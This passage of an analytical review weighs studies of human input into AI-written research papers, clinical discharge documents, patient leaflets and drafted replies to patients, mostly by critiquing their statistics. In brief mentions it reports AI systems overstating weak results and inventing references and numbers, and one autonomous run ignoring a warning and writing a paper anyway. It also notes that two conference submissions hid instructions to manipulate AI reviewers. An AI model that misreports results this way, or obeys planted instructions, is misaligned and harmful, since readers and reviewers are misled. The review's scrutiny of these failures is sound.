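The last column is recalculated because Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which ignores topics on which a schedule produced no valid paper. Late-only input and three checkpoints both score 50% by their measure, but out of ten topics, late-only input yielded three accepted papers and three checkpoints yielded five. Co-pilot mode still comes first, with seven. If every missing paper got the minimum score of 1, co-pilot mode would average 6.0 and step-by-step 5.2, which would reduce the gap from 2.1 points to 0.8.

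Ten topics are too few to separate most of these schedules. Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, gives the probability that two equally good schedules would differ by at least a given amount. That probability is about 65% for seven accepted papers versus five, and about 7% for seven versus two, the gap between co-pilot and autonomous mode. The test is somewhat crude here because it ignores the fact that every schedule used the same topics. The data suggest that co-pilot mode beats autonomous generation, but are too limited to show whether it beats three checkpoints.

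The three checkpoints may also have produced the most benefit per intervention. They required up to 30 interventions over the ten topics and produced three more accepted papers than autonomous mode, or one for every ten interventions. Moving from the checkpoints to co-pilot mode added another 30 interventions and two more accepted papers. Step-by-step approval used 230 interventions and did no better than the checkpoints. As with the course catalogue, the first interventions seem to have helped the most.

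### What early and late input can fix

Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that early and late input fix different faults. Early input makes an experiment feasible. In one project, the system planned to test 240 combinations of conditions, far more than it had time for. Human input cut the plan to 60 and named suitable statistical tests. Input at the writing stage comes too late to make that correction because the computing time has already been used.

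Human input late in the process keeps the paper's claims within its results. A well-designed experiment may show a small difference between two methods on three datasets, and the model may still write that one method is better in general. Someone who reads the analysis and the draft can have that sentence changed, but can't supply data that the experiment didn't collect.

A project on cross-validation shows how both kinds of fault can pass unnoticed. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly hiding part of the data, training on the rest and testing on the hidden part. The paper was supposed to compare several ways of dividing the data. The autonomous run tested eight and got exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them, but the system still wrote a paper.

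In the autonomous run, the system's safeguards against invented numbers didn't help, because the zeros were real log entries, even though they gave no basis for preferring one method over another. In the co-pilot run, humans told the system to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one would finish in time and that the paper claimed nothing absent from the logs. That run compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated its limitations. Its paper scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the autonomous paper.

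The fix in this example may not have required a person. During the autonomous run, an automatic check had already flagged the identical results and the zero variance, but the system carried on. A rule to stop on that warning might have been enough. In the co-pilot run, the debating agents also raised the two main objections, that the slowest method might not finish and that the design might not detect real differences. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the debate going better by chance.

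Agent Laboratory had the same weakness a year earlier. Its experiments sometimes gave 0% accuracy for every method, and the agents ran out of steps before correcting the problem.

The counts in the table don't support the early-and-late explanation as well as the examples do. If early input makes experiments feasible, it should produce more valid papers, but early-only input and no input each produced eight. Late-only input produced six, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its inability to create missing evidence. But a late-only run is identical to an autonomous run until stage 14, and autonomous runs can't create missing evidence either. The drop from eight to six is more likely due to chance. If chance can change the count by two papers in ten, it could also explain much of the difference between the other schedules.

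### Doubts about the comparison

Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions instead of human participants. The scripts were written to imitate an expert and inserted at the scheduled stages. The advice was never bad, and it was unaffected by fatigue or careless reading. If the scriptwriter had already seen the system fail on these topics, the advice also benefited from hindsight. The experiment can therefore show what good advice achieves at each stage, but not whether a busy researcher would give it.

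Liu and colleagues inspected 20 finished papers from the autonomous and step-by-step schedules. In all 20, the abstract came before the title. In 17, image captions had turned into section headings, and 16 included the same figure twice. Half of the runs on these schedules were supposed to have approval at each of 23 stages. The errors suggest that this approval differed from review by a real person, who would surely have noticed an abstract above the title.

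The experiment doesn't measure human time either, because a script stood in for the human. The number of interventions is a poor substitute, and that number is uncertain. The results table gives 6 interventions for co-pilot mode and 23 for step-by-step, but the text gives 19 and 29. Co-pilot mode also pauses when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, which might account for its extra 13, though Liu and colleagues don't reconcile the figures. With 19 interventions per paper, co-pilot mode would look much less efficient than the three checkpoints.

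The step-by-step schedule's low score is strange. Every schedule received the same input at the stages it covered, so step-by-step runs got everything that co-pilot runs got at the six important stages, plus 17 other interventions that mostly approved the work. Yet their papers scored two points lower. Liu and colleagues say that the approvals "add noise without information", but it is hard to see how telling the system to continue, which it would have done anyway, could lower the score by that much. The interventions were scripted, so the cause can't be reviewers who stopped reading after clicking "approve" many times. Chance and the extra pauses in co-pilot mode are both plausible explanations.

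A more serious problem is that human input may have raised some of the scores directly. Liu and colleagues label the two cross-validation scores as coming from stage 20, the quality check. If the other scores come from there too, then four of the schedules (three checkpoints, co-pilot, step-by-step and late-only) allowed human input at the stage where the system graded the paper. All four have higher average scores than the other three schedules. (The phase-boundary schedule probably skips stage 20, because none of the eight phases ends there.) An independent judge who saw only the finished papers could show whether input at this stage improved the papers or just raised their scores.

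Liu and colleagues used a stricter procedure for a separate test of the experiment stage alone. Two AI reviewers read the code, logs and write-up for 25 topics and settled their larger disagreements. Co-pilot mode scored 0.648 out of 1 and autonomous mode scored 0.596. An older rival system, AI Scientist v2, scored 0.419 with the same underlying model, so the system's design added more than three times as much to the score as human input did. This test leaves out most of the writing, so a smaller effect than the jump from 4.0 to 7.3 is not surprising, but the difference is large. About four-fifths of the gain from human input came from better analysis of the results, which supports the case for stepping in late.

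### Running the system again

Running the system several times and keeping the best paper is also a cheap alternative to human input. Liu and colleagues ran the autonomous version three times on each of the ten topics. The best papers averaged 5.62, higher than every schedule except co-pilot mode. Each run costs $3 to $15 in model fees, so three attempts cost at most $45.

Only three of those ten papers were accepted, though, compared with five under the three-checkpoint schedule, which had a lower average of 5.03. For the ten papers' average and acceptance count both to be right, the three accepted papers must have averaged more than 7, and most of the others must have fallen just short of 5. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, three tries per paper would give about five accepted papers. The lower count is weak evidence that the system repeatedly fails on some topics and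 needs different instructions for them.

Someone also has to pick the best of the three drafts. Liu and colleagues chose by score, which makes the average look better than a typical user's would, and the scores are not fully reliable. When they switched off the system's check for invented numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. A person choosing among the drafts would have to read them closely enough to catch such values, and that could easily take longer than answering three questions along the way.

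### Rescuing a stalled project

PaperClaw, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, lets people intervene at any time. The system works from a map of hypotheses. It tests one hypothesis at a time, adds follow-up questions only after a positive result and stops when it has enough evidence for a paper. A person can redirect the next hypothesis, question a result or ask for a new draft, and the system then reruns only the affected stages. Late corrections should therefore take less work than in a system that has to start again.

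Ye and colleagues compared one autonomous paper with one that a person had steered. They write that the two tied at 7.0 out of 10, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. Both papers scored 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigor. Most of the difference was in clarity, where the steered paper scored 8.0 and the autonomous one 7.1.

Another autonomous run only got as far as checking whether its experiment was feasible, and its draft, which had no results, scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs. This is plausible, since stuck projects have the most room to improve, but they didn't score any stalled run before and after a person got it going again. The two completed papers were also on different topics, and Claude was the only judge. With one paper on each side, even a two-point difference would have meant little.

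The same judge also gave Agent Laboratory's example papers 4.0 and AutoResearchClaw's 4.3, far below the 7.27 that Liu and colleagues report for their co-pilot papers. These scores are for different papers, but they show why a 7 in one study can't be compared with a 7 in another.

If Ye and colleagues are right, it's best for people to step in when a project stalls rather than at fixed points, and otherwise leave it alone. The cross-validation paper shows the risk of waiting for a stall. That run finished on time with a complete manuscript, and someone had to look at the numbers to see that anything was wrong.

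### A conference for papers led by AI

Each of these experiments used a single system and a few topics. In October 2025, a group mostly from Stanford University held Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions.

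Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis and the writing. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues say this suggests that better work tended to have more human involvement.

The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and 7 accepted papers. If fully AI-driven papers had done as well as the rest, about 11 would have been accepted, so the finding depends on a difference of about four papers. There is also no sign that acceptance rates rise steadily with human involvement. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%). If more human work reliably led to better papers, their share of acceptances should have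 been noticeably lower.

Even a larger gap wouldn't show that human involvement improved the papers, because the authors chose their own level of involvement. Experienced researchers may choose better questions and be less willing to leave the work to a model. Someone who wanted to see what a single request would produce might submit the result without caring much whether it was accepted. In both cases the less automated papers would do better, even if the human work added nothing.

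The authors also estimated the AI's share of the work themselves, and a conference for AI-led papers gave them a reason to estimate high. Few people could tell whether a model had done 90% or 96% of the work on a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same research questions at several levels of human involvement, as Liu and colleagues did with their script, but with live researchers randomly assigned to the levels.

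The disclosures are more useful for showing how people divide the work when they can choose. People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This resembles the early-only schedule in AutoResearchClaw, which was barely better than no human input. It also leaves the analysis and writing, where overclaiming happens, with the least supervision. Several authors complained that their models overstated weak results, and one reported that a high proportion of the references were invented or only loosely relevant.

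The organizers searched the web for the title of each reference and found a match for every one in only 111 submissions (44%). A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake, since titles can be misspelled and some works are not online. But many of the papers with unmatched references had human co-authors, who could easily have looked up the titles.

### The load on reviewers

AutoResearchClaw's results give a rough idea of how much reviewing human input during a project can save. In autonomous mode, a reader would have to go through an average of four completed papers to find one that scored at least 5. With three checkpoints the number falls to two, and in co-pilot mode to about 1.1. The researcher who provides the input and the reviewer who benefits are usually different people, so an author who skips the checkpoints saves time but leaves reviewers with more work.

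The speed of AI systems adds to reviewers' workload. Agent Laboratory took between 20 minutes and 1.75 hours to produce a paper, at a cost of $2.33 to $13.10. If a conference assigned three reviewers to each paper and each spent three hours on it (hypothetical figures), one copy of the slowest version, running continuously, would write about 14 papers a day and create about 125 hours of reviewing. Better models don't reduce this workload unless they also make papers quicker to check.

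Newer systems aim for much greater volume. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs many projects in parallel from topic descriptions a few paragraphs long. Over three months, it completed thousands of rounds of experiment, coding and audit in more than ten fields. People steered the work but wrote none of the code. One agent produces each piece of work, and another tries to find fault with it, starting fresh and using a different model where possible.

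In Sun and colleagues' design, a person sets the standards, settles questions that the agents can't and can block any piece of work. This keeps the number of human decisions per project low, but across hundreds of projects they still add up to a full-time job, and some are slow to make. They describe a "101st-paper trap", in which an agent reads a hundred papers and proposes the natural next idea, not knowing that the 101st paper already contains it. A reviewer who hasn't read that paper will also miss the overlap. *AGON* reports experience from running the system and doesn't compare different amounts of human steering.

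Agents4Science used AI to reduce human reviewers' workload. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored all 253 papers from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The experts read about 1.6 papers for each one accepted, instead of the 5.3 they would have read without this screening.

Bianchi and colleagues compared the AI scores with the experts' on those 79 papers. On average, GPT-5 was off by 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09, and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale. Gemini also scored papers much higher, averaging 4.23 over all submissions, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 2.3 for GPT-5. Because the filter used a plain average, one high score could be enough for a paper to pass, as with scores of 3, 3 and 6.

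In one case, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, but the human reviewer thought its experiments were either unfinished or selected to show only the good results.

Papers wrongly let through took up some expert time, but the organizers can count them. No expert read the 174 rejected papers, so nobody knows how many deserved a place, and the agreement figures come only from papers that the models had already scored highly. Sending even 20 randomly chosen rejected papers to experts would have given an estimate of how many were wrongly rejected.

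All three AI reviewers noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents, and one caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Such faults take a person a long time to find but almost no time to confirm once they are pointed out, so AI could save reviewers time here without deciding which papers go through. Authors could run the same check before submitting. AI screening also creates a new target for manipulation. Two submissions contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, but a separate automated scan caught both, and the organizers rejected them.

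## Hospital documents: unedited drafts, edited drafts and documents written by doctors

When a patient leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a *discharge summary*, a record of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. Some patients also need a *discharge referral*, a letter that transfers their care to another doctor. Doctors write these documents with or without a model, so researchers can easily get the human-only comparison group that the experiments on research papers lacked. The documents are also short enough to time in seconds.

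### The Kyoto trial

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a pilot trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. They randomly assigned 21 doctors either to write documents themselves or to edit a model's drafts. Four withdrew for lack of time before they knew their group, which left nine writers and eight editors. Each doctor produced a summary and a referral for six simulated patients, whose conditions ranged from cataract to optic neuritis. The model's drafts, saved before the editors changed them, made up the model-only arm.

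The drafting tool, CocktailAI, fills gaps in a template with fixed wording. Each gap contains an instruction to find one piece of information, such as the date of an operation. The model looks for it in the patient's record, and the software inserts the answer. The writers used the same templates without the instructions. Writers and editors could both copy and paste from the record, but the editors couldn't ask for a second draft.

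Five eye specialists, who didn't know which arm a document came from, scored it on six criteria, including accuracy, conciseness and possible harm. They also gave it an overall score out of 10:

| Document | Model only | Doctor only | Doctor editing a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referral | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing made the drafts better than the documents doctors wrote themselves. The difference was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries, where the true difference could be anywhere from 0.2 points in favor of the doctors' documents to 1.9 points in favor of the edited drafts. The unedited drafts scored lowest on most criteria, but they did about as well as the doctors' documents on possible harm.

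Takayama and colleagues suggest that with a draft, doctors don't have to find and arrange the facts themselves, so they can concentrate on judging them. That would explain how a mediocre draft can still help, though the trial didn't test the explanation.

### Faster summaries, slower referrals

In the trial, writing a summary took an estimated 446 seconds, and editing a draft took about 59 seconds (13%) less. Writing a referral took an estimated 170 seconds, and editing a draft took 53 seconds (31%) more. A doctor who prepared both documents for one patient would save six or seven seconds out of more than ten minutes by editing drafts.

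Neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. The data are compatible with editing being anywhere from 34% faster to 7% slower for summaries, and from 4% faster to 66% slower for referrals. A second analysis found both differences significant, but it treated every document as independent. A slow doctor is likely to be slow on all six patients, so six documents from one doctor are weaker evidence than six from different doctors. The main analysis takes this into account.

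Takayama and colleagues think the tool sped up summaries and slowed down referrals because of its rigid template. Summaries are highly standardized, but doctors like to phrase referrals in their own way. Doctors who wrote referrals from scratch had the same headings, though, so the template's structure can't be the whole explanation. Editing a draft also means reading it, checking it against the record and then rephrasing it, whereas a doctor writing from scratch can use their preferred style from the start.

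The order of the tasks may also have mattered. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Veeva, doctors wrote or edited the summary first, and timing began when they opened the patient's record, so the summary time included getting to know the patient. By the time they reached the referral, the writers had already found the main facts and put them into words, so a draft could save them little time. The editors had a second unfamiliar text to check. Writing a referral took 170 seconds and reviewing a draft took about 223, so by the break-even rule, drafts couldn't have saved time even if every one had been usable.

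Referrals also improved the most in quality when edited. The extra 53 seconds are worthwhile if the higher score means that the next doctor has fewer questions, but the patients were simulated, so no doctor received the referrals and this could not be checked.

### Doubts about the trial

The quality scores depend heavily on who gave them. Only one rater scored each patient's documents, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Two of the five raters had written the simulated records, and they scored the documents for three of the six patients. They knew which facts they had put in and may have favored documents that included them. All five raters co-wrote the paper, and the eye department had developed CocktailAI with Fitting Cloud, a company listed among the authors' affiliations.

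Blinding only partly protected against this. When asked to guess the arm, raters correctly identified 76% of the doctors' own summaries and 60% of the edited ones, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three arms.

The model-only average is probably based on far fewer distinct texts than the 48 summaries and 48 referrals in that arm. Takayama and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. Given the same record and template, the model would have produced nearly the same draft for all eight editors of each patient's document. That leaves about six different summaries, each scored eight times. One bad draft would count eight times, and a rater who recognized it could repeat the earlier score.

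Every doctor worked through the patients in the same order, so the effects of practice and fatigue can't be separated from the difficulty of each case. None of the doctors routinely used CocktailAI, so the editors might have become faster with more experience. Takayama and colleagues registered the trial six months after it ended. They say they had settled the protocol and analysis before enrolling anyone, but no public registration from that time confirms it.

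The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was a small one that they chose for its speed, and current models would probably write better drafts.

### When unedited drafts did better

In Seoul, doctors' edits did much less for the drafts. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited a model's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then compared the versions side by side without knowing their origin and scored them out of 5:

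| Criterion | Model only | Doctor only | Doctor editing a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.20 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 3.85 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and correct. The physicians apparently cut some things the raters wanted to keep. When a case involved other specialists, raters found the unedited draft more useful than the edited one.

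The Seoul drafts may have been better because people had put more work into the system beforehand. Song and colleagues trained their model further on medical text and on 592 discharge cases from their own hospital, and physicians chose which parts of the record it should read. Like the catalogue in Instructional Agents, this preparation is human direction given at the start, but here it is done once and serves every later note.

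The advantage of the unedited drafts is uncertain, however. Each draft appeared six times, once for each physician who had edited it, so raters could have learned to recognize it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant. That analysis used only a sixth of the ratings, so it could easily have missed a gap of 0.1 points.

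The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Some of that saving may be due to memory, because the physicians had already written up the same patients that day. The Kyoto trial avoided this problem by using different doctors for the two tasks.

Studies that compare only unedited drafts with doctors' documents also give mixed results. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and found that reviewers liked the two kinds of summary equally, although the model made more errors. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no difference in the total score, although the model's summaries were more concise and less complete. Both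 blinded reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

Unedited drafts can score better on average and still have a dangerous weakness. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026), family doctors in Spain gave unedited drafts 8.14 out of 10 and hospital doctors' reports 7.30. They knew which reports were AI drafts, so their opinion of AI may have influenced the scores. But they rated the drafts lower on allergies, because the model tended to use stock phrases that didn't make clear whether anyone had checked for allergies. Reviewers with little time should probably check that section first.

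### Time that doctors feel they save

Other hospitals report larger time savings than Kyoto's eye department. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) found that the median time for a rehabilitation summary at a general hospital in the same city fell from 23 minutes to 10, including checking and correction. The checking was necessary because 9 of 11 sampled drafts contained at least one error. But the therapists timed themselves with stopwatches, and the groups measured before and after the tool was introduced only partly overlapped.

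Estimated writing times can exaggerate the time saved by editing a model's draft. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that doctors corrected a model's eye-clinic summary in 54 seconds and estimates that writing one would have taken 110. The estimate is the length of the doctor's original text divided by typing speed. The originals averaged 501 characters, while the corrected drafts averaged 352. Typing a text as short as the corrected draft would have taken about 77 seconds, which reduces the saving from about 55 seconds to 23. However, the estimate leaves out the time a doctor spends thinking before typing, and including it would make the saving larger.

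Doctors' estimates of the time they save can be even further from the measured savings. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors received draft summaries for their real patients every morning. The doctors thought the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but logs from the medical record system showed savings of at most three minutes.

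The researchers think this is because revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one from scratch. The doctors also reported less burnout after the pilot, so the relief may be real even if it hardly shows up in the logs. One doctor said she saved little time but valued a draft that mentioned a patient's anemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of. A hospital that wants to discharge more patients per day should still base its plans on the three-minute figure.

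### Leaflets on jaw disorders

Patients often read leaflets without a doctor present, so leaflets have to be clear as well as accurate. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, Han, Shi and Dai (2026) compared four sets of Chinese leaflets on 15 topics about jaw disorders: the originals, rewrites by Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites by two specialists, and Claude's rewrites after the same specialists had edited them. Blinded clinicians scored accuracy and completeness together. Other raters used a standard checklist to measure *actionability*, which is how clearly a text tells readers what to do.

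| Version | Accuracy and completeness (out of 5) | Actionability | Characters per sentence | Specialist's minutes per leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.15 | 16.7% | 33.9 | – |
| Claude only | 3.23 | 95.6% | 21.1 | 0 |
| Specialist only | 4.48 | 46.7% | 27.3 | 18.5 |
| Specialist editing Claude's draft | 4.49 | 95.6% | 20.4 | 5.1 |

The edited leaflets were as accurate as the specialists' own and as actionable as Claude's, and they took 72% less of the specialists' time than rewriting. Claude's advice on cleaning a bite splint, for example, was easier to act on than a specialist's. The specialist wrote that patients must clean it promptly after eating, while Claude told them to use a soft toothbrush and cool or lukewarm water, and never hot water, which would deform the splint. None of the specialists' 15 leaflets reached the checklist's 70% threshold, but 13 of the edited ones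 did.

Claude had an advantage because Han and colleagues asked it for step-by-step instructions at a sixth-grade reading level, but asked the specialists only for what they considered the best leaflet. In a small test on three topics, Claude's text was also less actionable when it was asked to be concise and objective. Specialists given the same instructions as Claude might have written clearer leaflets.

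Claude's low accuracy score may reflect gaps in the originals rather than mistakes it introduced. The score also covers completeness, and Claude's rewrites scored almost the same as the originals. The specialists could add what the originals left out. Compared with the documents the specialists wrote themselves, the edited versions scored higher on six topics, lower on six and the same on three. The edited version scored 4.2 against 3.2 on splints, and 4.2 against 5.0 on diet.

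The time saving is less certain than the table suggests. The specialists reported their own times, and the Stanford pilot shows how misleading such reports can be. The specialists had probably also rewritten each leaflet before they saw Claude's version, because Han and colleagues chose Claude only after comparing four models. If so, the specialists already knew what the leaflet should say, and one starting fresh would need more than five minutes.

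Some of the readability figures look wrong. Han and colleagues say they kept the originals to 300 to 500 characters, but report an average of 2,438. Claude's drafts supposedly averaged 4,847, so a specialist who finished in 5.1 minutes would have had to read about 950 characters a minute, even with no time spent on edits. They also report that common characters made up only 40% of the edited text and 57% of the original, although the 3,500 most frequent characters, which their list contained, normally cover nearly all of a Chinese text. The sentence lengths may still be right, since an error that multiplied the character and sentence counts equally wouldn't affect them.

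Only six patients gave ratings, too few to show whether the leaflets were easier to understand. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* gives somewhat better evidence that models can write clearly for patients. Readers gave the AI-generated letter a median rating of 4 for ease of reading and understanding, compared with 2 for the original letter.

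### What a percentage edited can show

When nobody has timed the reviewers, the amount of text they changed can serve as a rough measure of their work. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used this measure at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They studied the *hospital course*, the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. For each of 100 stays, a trainee doctor edited both a model's version and the version the patient's own doctors had written, without knowing which was which. The trainees changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'.

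Small and colleagues calculated this percentage by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer version. In a summary of 1,500 characters, moving a 300-character paragraph can count as 600 edits, or 40%. The edit rate from translation research would count that move as a single edit, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

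The model's summaries were closer than the doctors' to the quality standard the trainees were aiming for. However, Small and colleagues had written that standard and spent six weeks adjusting the model's instructions to fit it, while the doctors had written their summaries for everyday use. The model's summaries were also longer, so the same number of edits changes a smaller percentage of the text. The difference in total characters changed (617 versus 782) wasn't statistically significant.

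The percentage can't show whether the model saved time, because the trainees had only three minutes to edit each text. With ten minutes, they might have changed much more of both the model's texts and the doctors'. The percentage also doesn't measure the quality of the finished text. Senior doctors rated the edited versions about equal overall. They found the model's more complete but slightly more likely to contain false statements that the trainees had missed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital system plans a randomized trial that will measure both time and quality.

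A review can be slow even when the reviewer changes little of the draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 draft reports for patients with chronic diseases and changed only about 8% of the content. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant the same as writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues explain that the physicians checked every statement because they remained responsible for all of them.

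A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the draft was bad, either. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) analyzed 30,000 patient visits with notes drafted by a commercial tool. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. Many of these changes add information only the doctor had, such as an unrecorded conversation. Other edits merely turn paragraphs into bullet points or expand abbreviations.

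The doctors in the Kyoto trial had never met the patients and knew only what was in the record. On a real ward, doctors would also have to add what they had seen and heard, so editing would take longer than it did in the trial. The unedited drafts would probably score even lower against the doctors' own documents.

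## Draft replies to patients and visit notes: reading time and missed errors

Clinics also use models to draft notes from recorded consultations and replies to patients' online messages. Hospital software logs when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can see which part of the work a draft speeds up. The logs don't record whether the clinician noticed a mistake in the draft. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance where the mistakes are.

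### One message from arrival to sending

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who had had norovirus, a stomach bug, and was due to send a stool sample to a Dutch hospital. A model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the message, instructions for that category and parts of the patient's record, such as the medication list. The doctor saw the message and the draft together and could start from the draft or a blank page.

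The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks and advised waiting that long. The doctor's reply opened with sympathy, named the test the sample was for, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A draft like this saves typing only where the doctor agrees with it, and the doctor also has to read it and compare it with the record.

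Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them. The table gives median times in seconds, so the times for separate stages don't add up to the total.

| How the reply began | Replies | Reading | Composing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Draft, at least 10% match with the sent reply | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |
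| Draft, less than 10% match | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |

When clinicians kept a fair amount of the draft, they composed the reply 14 seconds faster but spent 19 seconds longer reading first. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. In most cases where they started from the draft, they seem to have replaced nearly all of it, which took longer than either alternative. (The 10% line is shaky, though. On a second measure of overlap, the replies in the bottom row still shared 58% of their words with the draft.)

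The clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they probably chose the good ones, so the table can't show how a draft changes the time spent on the same message. There was also no group without drafts. Even clinicians who started from a blank page saw a draft, and they may have spent some of their 34 seconds reading it.

Replies based on a draft were also about 60% longer and took the same time to write. The extra 20 words are a benefit if patients want them, but nobody asked patients whether they did. The hospital had also limited the drafts by instructing the model not to give medical advice, to comply with European rules on medical devices. That may be one reason why neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and cancer specialists only 21%.

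### Where the time saving comes from

American hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 US studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the 35 studies used simulated or de-identified messages, so the findings on adoption and time come from a small number of pilots.

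One of the earliest pilots, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, reported that clinicians used 20% of drafts after five weeks. The Dutch figure was 58%, though only 25% of all replies there kept a tenth or more of the draft. The American pilot found no change in reading, writing or total time, yet clinicians reported a lower task load and less emotional exhaustion. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, which covered 122 physicians, reading time rose, reply time stayed the same and replies became longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* described more favorable results from a New York University study, in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might cancel this out.

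In an experiment at an Indian eye hospital, an AI draft saved doctors more time when they could edit it directly than when they had to instruct the model to change it. For *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) collected three answers to each of 144 common questions about cataract surgery. One doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. An answer took 52 seconds on average to write from scratch, 28 to edit and 46 to revise through instructions.

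Doctors in the editing group changed only 34 of their 144 drafts. Those 34 took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each, so nearly all of the time saved came from drafts that doctors approved unchanged. When doctors changed a draft by instructing the model, they took 85 seconds, partly because they needed an average of 2.6 instructions.

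Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the draft-based answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. But the answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, roughly one sentence, compared with 335 for the edited drafts. The questions were also general, with no patient record to consult. If checking a reply to a real patient means looking up a recent blood test, a doctor can't responsibly approve the draft in 21 seconds.

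### Accepting what one would not have written

A clinician's own reply often has little in common with the model's draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts by three small models with replies that expert clinicians wrote to the same messages. When the models were given minimal instructions, their drafts included 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched those replies. To turn such a draft into exactly the reply they would have written, a clinician would have to delete nearly all of it and add about three-quarters of the reply.

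The eye doctors nevertheless left three-quarters of their drafts unchanged. The models and questions were different, but the contrast suggests that doctors accept a lot of text they wouldn't have written. Much of this is harmless, since there are many good ways to answer a patient, but sometimes it changes the advice. One doctor in Sharma and colleagues' study normally tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. The draft gave one week, and the doctor left it because it was "not completely wrong".

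### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct more serious errors, in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

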